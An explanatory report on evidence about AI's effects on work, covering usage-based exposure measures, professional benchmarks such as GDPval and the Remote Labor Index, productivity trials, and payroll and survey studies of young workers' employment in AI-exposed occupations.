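Claude's users differ from American workers as a whole. About 30 percent of the people in Anthropic's survey had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US employees, and only 12 percent of respondents were women. Exposure estimates also vary between products. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* calculated occupational exposure separately from Claude and ChatGPT data. Scores ranged from 5 to 62 percent with the Claude data but only from 27 to 40 percent with the ChatGPT data. Much of this difference is probably because the ChatGPT figures cover 41 broad activities, while the Claude figures cover 17,659 tasks, and averaging over broad activities makes occupations look more alike.

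Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Yin and Ogut point out that a rise in measured exposure after a new model comes out may reflect new users joining the platform as well as better AI. On Claude's website, the share of conversations for personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, as more casual users signed up.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they can cover every AI product at once. In a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, nearly 40 percent of Americans reported using generative AI in late 2024. AI use is also spread over many more kinds of work in survey data than in chat records. The most common 5 percent of tasks account for 19 percent of use in survey data that Yin and Ogut cite, compared with 57 percent in chat records. But people may misremember what they used AI for, and surveys rarely describe tasks in as much detail as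 chat records do.

AI may do a task well even if little use is recorded. Lawyers, for example, may use specialised legal services that Anthropic cannot see. The many tasks with no observed exposure include some that AI can't do, some that nobody has tried to do with AI and some that people do with another AI product.

The feasibility filter adds a different kind of error. It gives a score of zero to any task that the 2023 ratings ruled out, however often people now use Claude for it. Only 3 percent of recorded Claude use fell on such tasks, so the filter has excluded little use so far, but it could matter more as agents take on work that the 2023 raters considered out of reach.

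Anthropic and Microsoft, which publish these measures, also sell the products. Both use LLMs to classify the conversations. *Economic primitives*, Anthropic's January 2026 report, describes how the company asks Claude questions about transcripts of Claude's conversations. Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft checked a sample of their classifications against human judgements. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was about 0.40 between the LLM and people and about 0.51 among people. Microsoft has published the resulting scores but cannot release the conversations, for legal and privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot reclassify them.

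Commercial interest could push the results either way, since high use advertises a product and signs of job loss invite regulation. Anthropic published the fall in young people's hiring even though it was not good publicity. But outside researchers can check only what the companies choose to release. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Microsoft's main scores describe chatbot use in 2024, and Anthropic last updated the public data page for its index on June 26, 2026, before it released its current models.

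## Trials and benchmarks: how AI performs on professional work

Usage records show which tasks people bring to Claude or Copilot, but little about the quality of the results. To measure quality, researchers give AI systems professional work and have experts judge the output, or they run trials that randomly assign which workers may use AI.

### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

The best-known test of AI working alone is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product (GDP). It covers 44 occupations with a large total wage bill and mostly digital work, drawn from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modelled on their own work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe one in which an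 account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. An expert needs about seven hours for the average task.

The main scores come from 220 of the 1,320 tasks. A professional from the same occupation received the request, its accompanying files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human expert, then ranked the work. Each comparison took over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beat or tied with the expert's. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from AI, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

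When GDPval came out in autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47.6 percent. The latest comparable score is 84.9 percent, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports for a model released in April 2026. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis has run newer models on the tasks and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, but it rates the models against each other, so its ratings don't show how often they match a professional. The share of tasks on which the best model does so is probably higher than 84.9 percent by now.

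A score of 84.9 percent means that, in that share of comparisons, graders liked the AI's version of a fairly short, clearly described task at least as much as the expert's. It does not mean that AI can do 85 percent of the work in these occupations. Two experts comparing the same pair of deliverables agreed 71 percent of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how serious GPT-5's failures were by asking other experts to rate the deliverables that had lost. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic", a label for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly six comparisons in ten, so around one deliverable in fifty would have been catastrophic in real use. There are no published figures of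 this kind for GPT-5.5.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a test from work that people had already done for money. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, paid 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, for samples of past projects. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs, data analysis and web games. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished product. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

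An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the whole project. Three people compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which most of them say yes and consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators agree more than 94 percent of the time, much more often than GDPval's, although agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the AI's work failed.

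When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six out of 240. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent. One agent supplied eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and simple interactive charts.

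Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the latest top score, 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July 2026 and gives the score as 16.1 percent. GPT-6 Astra is not on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

Better test conditions account for some of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. Agents in the latest round had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The launch score therefore probably understated what AI could do in 2025, and the sixfold increase overstates how much the models themselves improved.

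The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project. If every attempt had used all of it, each accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the freelancers charged on average. Many attempts may have cost less than the limit, and a client who knew in advance which projects AI would get right could pay much less per accepted project.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9 percent of comparisons on GDPval but in 6.3 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Because both results are for the same model, the difference must come mainly from the work and how people judged it.

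| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks written by professionals for the test | Mostly past projects from a freelance platform |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, videos, 3D models, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Latest best score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

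The evidence is mixed on whether AI does worse on longer tasks. On GDPval, models did better on tasks that take a person under two hours than on longer ones, but on the Remote Labor Index, the success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music as an example of work that is quick for a skilled person but that AI still can't do, whereas AI can finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

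The type of product matters more. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index leans towards multimedia because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the results, and AI models are weaker with images, video and sound than with text. The 15.8 percent is therefore little reassurance for accountants or lawyers, whose work is more like the tasks in GDPval.

Whole projects are also harder than their parts. If a project has ten parts and an agent has an independent 85 percent chance of getting each one right, it gets all ten right only about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰). Real errors aren't independent, and GDPval's tasks are not parts of the freelance projects, so the closeness to 15.8 percent is a coincidence. But the example shows how AI can be good at most pieces of a job and still rarely finish it. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a newer test of long professional workflows,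 shows a similar pattern. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4 percent but passes only 45.9 percent of the tasks.

GDPval's detailed instructions also make the work easier. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a number in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The freelance projects also come with everything the agent needs, so detailed instructions cannot explain the gap between the two tests. But the result suggests that both tests overstate performance in an office where nobody writes such careful instructions.

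A third test, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law in messier conditions. The agent has to find what it needs among files that include unrelated clients and half-finished projects. According to Brand and Burnham, the best model in February 2026 scored 30 percent on this test, while the best GDPval score was 74 percent. The APEX tasks take experts only about two hours, but Mercor selected for difficulty and used AI to make them harder, so they may be harder than ordinary work.

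### How much time a good score saves

Someone has to check the AI's work, and Patwardhan and colleagues included this in an estimate of the time saved. An expert has the AI attempt the task, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task personally:

expected time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Here w is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, taken from its win rate. An expert takes 404 minutes on average, and checking the AI's work takes 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 0.39, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent. For GPT-4o, an older model with a w of 0.125, the expected time is 464 minutes, longer than doing the work without AI.

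If GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 percent replaces w and nothing else changes, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes, less than half the original. The expert would spend 109 of those minutes checking. Brand and Burnham likewise expect people across professional work to do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and verifying.

The formula assumes that an expert starts again when a draft is flawed, although repairing it would often be cheaper, and it leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. With GPT-5, the saving on a task worth $361 was about $55. If one deliverable in fifty contained a catastrophic error and the checker missed it every time, an average loss of $2,750 per error would wipe out the saving, and a missed legal deadline can easily cost more than that.

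### Trials of people working with AI

Trials measure AI's effect on output rather than calculating it. Researchers assign AI at random, so the groups are otherwise alike and a difference in their output is very likely due to AI. In a review of studies up to September 2025, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, where participants do set tasks for researchers, and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, which take place in people's real jobs. Gains were generally lower still in natural experiments, where an employer or platform introduced AI for its own reasons and researchers studied the results afterwards.

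Gains should shrink outside the laboratory, because a set task is only part of a job. If a lawyer spends half the day drafting, a 40 percent productivity gain on drafting raises their total output by only about 17 percent. The review attributes the lower figures partly to firms having to fit AI into their existing systems and habits.

The trials are weaker evidence about professional work than their number suggests. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rated the tasks in them by how much knowledge they need, how clear the goal is, how much the steps depend on each other and how much context a person must have. They called a task complex if it was demanding on at least three of these measures. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Summarising one medical record would probably count as simple, unlike deciding how to argue a negligence case. Most trials used GPT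 models or products built on them, such as Copilot, and all the trials predate the models that now lead the benchmarks.

Early trials of generative AI found that novices gained the most, which suggested that AI would narrow the gap between beginners and experts. In controlled experiments on simple tasks, inexperienced and weaker workers still benefit most. Results are mixed in field experiments and on complex tasks, and whether beginners or experts gain more depends on the work and on how the employer introduced AI. One review found larger gains among workers who already knew the project and judged their own abilities accurately, and people usually get to know a project through experience. The novice advantage on simple tasks therefore may not extend to a whole profession.

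### Why firms might hire fewer novices

Even in this narrower form, the finding is hard to reconcile with payroll records, which show falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations. If AI makes beginners much more productive, they should become better value for employers.

In light of these trials, the most convincing explanation is that many novices gain because they hand in the AI's work, which Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call "passive pasting". Suppose a novice's report scores 50 out of 100 without AI, a senior colleague's scores 85, and one written by AI alone scores 80. With AI, the novice scores 80 and the senior scores 90, so a trial would report a gain of 30 points for the novice and 5 for the senior. But the novice has added nothing to the AI's report, so a firm that can ask the AI directly has little reason to pay for the novice's help with reports. Trials compare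 novices with and without AI, whereas employers often choose between a novice and a senior who both have AI.

Checking AI's work also favours experienced workers. One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted floor plans and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive image with an image generator, but the 3D model the image was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a person has to open the 3D model in the right software and know what a good one looks like. If reviewing takes most of the remaining time, as in the calculation for GPT-5.5, the firm needs people who can do it. Meanwhile, the well-described tasks that AI does best are the ones a senior would otherwise give to a junior.

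A firm may also need fewer people overall if its customers don't buy much more when its work gets cheaper. If it shrinks by not hiring, beginners lose out even if AI helps them more than it helps anyone else.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release. Profiles, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting whom clients hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This shift is what one would expect if AI narrowed the differences between workers, and it hurts freelancers who charge more for their experience.

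Novices did not necessarily do well. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that demand for novices fell on online platforms, at least in work that AI complements. Cheap freelancers aren't always novices, since they may have years of experience and live in a country with low wages. Clients hire freelancers for one project at a time, whereas a firm that hires a graduate is partly paying for skills the graduate will have later. The firm will pay less for those future skills if it expects AI to have them by then, though no trial has tested this. Trials usually give AI to people who already have a job or a task, so they cannot show whom a firm would have hired.

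### What the tests leave out

Both benchmarks exclude much of what professionals do. GDPval has no tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, team projects and anything else that involves dealing with a client. GDPval could test the hypothetical lawyer's drafting but not the court appearances or the searches through the firm's files. Wan and colleagues note that GDPval also covers fewer than 5 percent of American occupations.

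In law and medicine, a licensed person is liable for advice or a prescription no matter who or what drafted it, but nobody is liable for work done in a test. Because of this liability, a firm might keep professionals on work that AI does equally well, or it might keep only one professional to sign work that five used to do. The benchmarks don't show which is more likely.

A fixed set of tasks also cannot show how demand changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, that clients were combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. A list of past projects doesn't include this new work, so freelancers might still have plenty to do even if an AI could complete all 240.

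Trials usually give AI to individual workers and leave the rest of the firm unchanged. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, traditional companies often change little about how they organise work even when individual employees become more productive, while open-source software developers have shifted time from managing projects to writing code. The gains in most trials may therefore understate what firms could achieve by reorganising their work around AI, and a firm that did so might need far more or far fewer people.

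## Payroll records: young workers in exposed occupations

Unlike trials of AI, payroll records can show whom firms hire. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and occupation. The study first appeared in August 2025, and its August 2026 version covers the months up to June 2026. It contains the most discussed evidence that AI is already reducing employment. It finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations.

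### The payroll sample

ADP runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. The researchers kept only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm signing up with ADP would not look like a burst of hiring. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, but it also excludes firms that opened or closed in those years. A second sample, of firms with records since January 2018, includes the period before the pandemic.

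Job titles were missing for roughly 30 percent of the sample, so the researchers filled in what they could from other months of the same person's record. They then sorted occupations into exposure quintiles by GPT-4's beta ratings. Quintiles depend only on how occupations rank, which is the more reliable part of the scores. Results were similar under five other exposure measures, and employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13 percent.

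### How the 19 percent arises

Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4 percent. The researchers therefore see no widespread job loss from AI. The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 100 | 89 |
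| Three least exposed quintiles | 100 | 110 |

If exposed occupations had kept pace, their index would also stand at 110. It stands at 89, a shortfall of 19 percent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Employment of young people in these occupations fell by 11 percent, and the rest of the shortfall is growth that the occupations missed, so the 19 percent is not the share who lost their jobs.

The calculation can also count one person's change of occupation twice. Suppose the more exposed and less exposed occupations each have 1,000 young workers, and 50 people who would have become junior analysts train as nurses' aides instead. The groups now have 950 and 1,050 workers, a shortfall of 9.5 percent, although only 5 percent of the exposed jobs have gone. Some movement of this kind is likely, but it did not offset the whole decline. The two most exposed quintiles had about 57 percent of the age group's jobs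 in 2022, so their decline cut the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the other quintiles added back about 4 percent, which left the total about 2 percent lower.

Overall employment can remain stable despite a large gap among young workers because they hold a small share of jobs. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which is updated monthly, workers aged 22 to 25 had 7.4 percent of the jobs in a sample of 4.6 million people. If 57 percent of those jobs were in exposed occupations and 21 in every 100 of these are now missing, the loss is about 41,000 jobs, or 0.9 percent of the sample.

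Older workers show no comparable gap. Among 35- to 49-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations grew by about 10 percent, much as it did in other occupations. In both software development and customer service, employment fell steeply among workers aged 22 to 25 and grew among those over 40. Among home health aides, whose work AI can do little to speed up, employment has grown fastest in the youngest group.

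In July 2026, young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly summary. It was the 34th month in a row with a year-over-year decline, a run that began in October 2023. ADP Research reported a larger decline of 4.3 percent for June, but one smaller figure is not enough to show that the decline is easing.

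### Hiring and departures

To see whether firms were hiring fewer people or losing more, the researchers counted a hire when a worker appeared on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a departure when a worker disappeared from it. Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Young workers' departure rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, whereas mass dismissals would have raised it. The employment gap comes from hiring, which slowed more in exposed occupations.

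A general hiring freeze could cause some of this even without AI. In Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames entry-level problems on a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so many people enter them at 22 or later, whereas a 23-year-old warehouse worker may have been in the job for years. When every firm stops hiring, the exposed occupations therefore lose more of their youngest workers. The researchers reply that the same divergence appears in occupations that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the figures for that age group are more erratic.

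Pay has hardly changed. Base salaries of young workers followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, both for people who stayed in their jobs and for new hires. Employers may be reluctant to cut pay, even for new staff, and may find it easier to leave positions empty. However, ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

### Where use is automating

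The decline is steepest in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, as measured by Anthropic's records of Claude use. A single regression on automating use, complementary use and total use estimates the effect of each while holding the other two constant. For workers aged 22 to 25, occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The gap was 4 points for ages 26 to 30, and under 2 points and not statistically significant for older groups. Complementary use made no clear difference for young workers, but for workers over 40 it was associated with growth 1.5 to 2.4 points higher.

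This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved. High interest rates or remote work could easily reduce hiring in office jobs, but they don't as easily explain why hiring would fall mainly in the office jobs where people delegate tasks to Claude. Still, those tasks are often simple and easy to check, and firms may cut back on entry-level workers in such jobs for other reasons, such as moving the work abroad.

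To explain why age matters, the researchers distinguish codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, gained through practice. A new lawyer knows the rules of evidence but learns with experience to tell when a witness is about to falter. The researchers had an OpenAI model rate 7,514 job titles for both kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers disappears when the researchers account for education, so it may only reflect a weak job market for graduates.

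### From 13 percent to 19 percent

The headline estimate of the relative decline has risen twice since August 2025, partly because the method changed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* put it at 13 percent in its August 2025 version and 16 percent in its November 2025 version. Both figures came from a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects a whole firm at once. The latest figure, 19 percent, comes from dividing 0.89 by 1.10, with no adjustment. By that simpler method, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in eleven months, rather than the six points between the first and latest headline figures.

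The researchers prefer the new measure because it requires no modelling choices. But the old method now gives weaker results. After they improved how they match ADP's job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations, they ran the August 2025 specification again on data to June 2026:

| Workers aged 22 to 25, relative to the least exposed quintile | August 2025 release | Same method, data to June 2026 |
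|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| Second most exposed quintile | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |

The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size, and p is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference. The effect in the second most exposed quintile held up, but the one in the most exposed quintile halved and could now be due to chance. With looser rules about which firms to include, both are significant, at −6.8 and −11.3. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary published alongside the revision, that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI causes.

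### The pandemic boom and interest rates

Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The researchers interpret the first 13 points of that fall as a reversal of the boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal can't explain the whole fall.

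The argument works well against the idea that the whole decline is an after-effect of the pandemic, but less well as evidence that ChatGPT caused it. The gap moved by about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 and has moved by about 0.4 points a month since, so the decline did not speed up when generative AI arrived. Attributing the later decline to ChatGPT requires an earlier cause to have faded just as AI took over at about the same strength, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

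*Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet for the Economic Innovation Group, argues that the 16 percent figure may reflect higher interest rates. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms often hire less when borrowing is expensive. The payroll researchers reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have low AI exposure. Accounting for that sensitivity barely changes their estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and fell. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms and consultancies.

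Technology companies hired heavily in the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change in 2022 also stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately. Either could have hurt young programmers in particular, but leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

### Remote work and education

Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and that remote work is a more likely cause than AI. Managers may hesitate to hire beginners they would have to train over video calls. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do from home.

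To test such explanations, the researchers compared the most and least exposed quintiles, adding controls for other occupational characteristics one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, with standard errors in brackets.

| Accounting for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
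|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 (3.6) | 19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 (4.1) | 17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | 15.2 (4.6) | 18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 (5.3) | 5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | 8.0 (5.7) | 5.1 (7.5) |

Remote work explains little of the pattern in the ADP payroll records. Lambert and Schindler reached the opposite conclusion from online professional profiles and job postings, where the link with AI exposure mostly vanishes once they account for remote work. *Canaries* applied the same method to the ADP records and found that the link with AI exposure survived, while the one with remote work did not. The difference must come from the data or from how the two teams defined juniors, one by job level and the other by age. Nobody has yet shown which data set is more accurate.

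Adjusting for education matters much more. It cuts the estimate roughly in half, to about 9 points, and in the sample since 2021 the remaining effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If graduates' job prospects have worsened for some other reason, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, the lower figures are the better estimates. The researchers argue that AI may instead affect jobs through education. Generative AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education would remove part of the effect they want to measure. They treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

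It is hard to tell from the data whether AI or worsening university education is to blame, because exposure and education are so closely correlated. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so there are no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. Among jobs where few people have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and shrank in the most exposed, which worsening university education cannot explain. But among jobs where most people have degrees, employment of young workers fell almost regardless of exposure, which weakens the claim that AI is the main cause.

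### A sample that shows more than national surveys

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and more of them are in manufacturing and wholesale trade. The sample also has a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the country does. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed one between 2022 and 2024. In the national survey, it grew 2.2 points less, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more.

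In professional services, information and finance, the two sources agree closely, with gaps of 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 25 points more in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, while the ADP data show it growing 7 points less. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for part of the discrepancy. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's national gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

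Young people who would once have taken office jobs at large companies may be finding similar work in hospitals, schools, local government or new firms that ADP's sample misses. If so, the 19 percent is a real change at ADP's clients but is larger than the loss of opportunities for all young Americans in exposed occupations.

Differences between states offer some support for a link with AI. In the states with the most Claude use per worker, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 percent, and the decline was smallest in the states with the least use. States with heavy use probably also have more technology firms, so this test is weaker than a comparison of firms that adopted AI with firms that did not.

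### Evidence that the trouble began earlier

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment benefit records to calculate unemployment risk by occupational group, state and month from January 2015 to October 2025. Morgan Frank had used such records in earlier work to test exposure scores. People in highly exposed occupations normally have a risk of unemployment 20 to 80 percent lower than others. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023. The risk in exposed occupations then levelled off instead of rising further as AI spread.

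The narrowing follows the central bank's interest rate closely. When Frank and colleagues let the effect of the interest rate vary with exposure, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. When they left the interest rate out, AI seemed to have a large effect in that period. A study that only compares the years before and after November 2022 could therefore attribute the effect of higher interest rates to AI.

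These results conflict with the payroll data less than they seem to. People claim benefits after losing a job, whereas the *Canaries* gap comes from jobs that young people never got. Recent graduates often cannot claim benefits, and the benefit records combine all ages and sort workers into only about two dozen broad occupational groups. If a firm stopped hiring junior analysts but kept its senior ones, the records would not show the change.

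The same study's second data set is more relevant, since it covers 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles with people's degrees and first jobs. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 started fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same point after graduation, and this was already so before ChatGPT. Recent classes also fell behind in well-paid jobs, exposed or not, so the problem looks broader than AI. When Frank and colleagues followed every class for the same length of time, they no longer found that graduates in exposed jobs now search longer than their classmates.

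They also used 3 million course syllabuses to compare what graduates had studied. After ChatGPT's release, people whose courses covered more tasks that AI can speed up found their first jobs slightly faster than other graduates. That would be surprising if AI had made their skills worthless, but the effects are small, and because students choose their own courses, the courses may not explain the difference.

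Frank and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the timing argument. Language models improved gradually, and employers may act on what they expect AI to do. ChatGPT's release was a bigger jump in publicity than in capability, so the absence of a break in November 2022 does not rule out AI as a cause of declines in 2024 or 2025. The Stanford dashboard cites a February 2026 update in which the *Canaries* researchers reached a similar view. With the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and other causes probably explain the earlier part.

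Job postings give little support to the idea that AI reduces demand for junior workers in particular. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared postings in more and less exposed occupations. According to Frank and colleagues' summary, postings in exposed occupations began to fall relative to the others before ChatGPT was released, and within the most exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles fell at similar rates.

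### Graduates in the summer of 2026

The summer of 2026 was a good time to check whether AI was shutting graduates out of work, because AI use at work had become widespread and a new class was looking for jobs. Economists Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu did so with the Current Population Survey in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). They define recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who have left education. Graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so a fair comparison is with earlier summers.

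Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 was in line with the previous four summers and had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Official unemployment counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who say they want a job but are not searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

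The result rules out a sudden collapse in the graduate job market of the kind some business leaders had predicted. It is much weaker evidence against a slow decline. The four earlier summers include 2023, 2024 and 2025, when the *Canaries* gap was already opening, so damage that built up over those years would be part of the baseline. Young graduates are a small group in a household survey, which makes modest changes hard to detect. The survey also counts graduates as employed if they wanted to be programmers but work in a café.

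SIEPR puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6 percent in early 2026 and calls their job market the most challenging in years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. If AI were the main cause, one would expect graduates to fare distinctly worse than non-graduates.

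### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores show which jobs AI could affect, but not which firms use it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026), the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to identify those firms using LinkedIn résumés and job postings from over 280,000 American firms. They looked for vacancies for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work, and used an LLM to exclude postings that merely mentioned the technology. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one such vacancy. These adopters are only 3.7 percent of the firms but have about 16 percent of the jobs.

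Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. From the first quarter of 2023, it fell at adopters relative to other firms, by about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment continued to grow. The junior decline came mostly from less hiring. Departures of junior staff also fell, and promotions rose very slightly. Within adopting firms, junior jobs in highly exposed occupations shrank by about 7 percent relative to less exposed ones. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in these firms' junior job advertisements but not in their senior ones.

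This is stronger evidence that AI is the cause than a comparison of occupations, since a poor market for graduates or higher interest rates should affect adopters and non-adopters alike. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that junior employment at adopting firms responds differently to changes in interest rates. But the firms that hire AI integrators are larger and were already expanding their senior staff faster than other firms before ChatGPT, so they may have been moving towards fewer, more experienced employees anyway.

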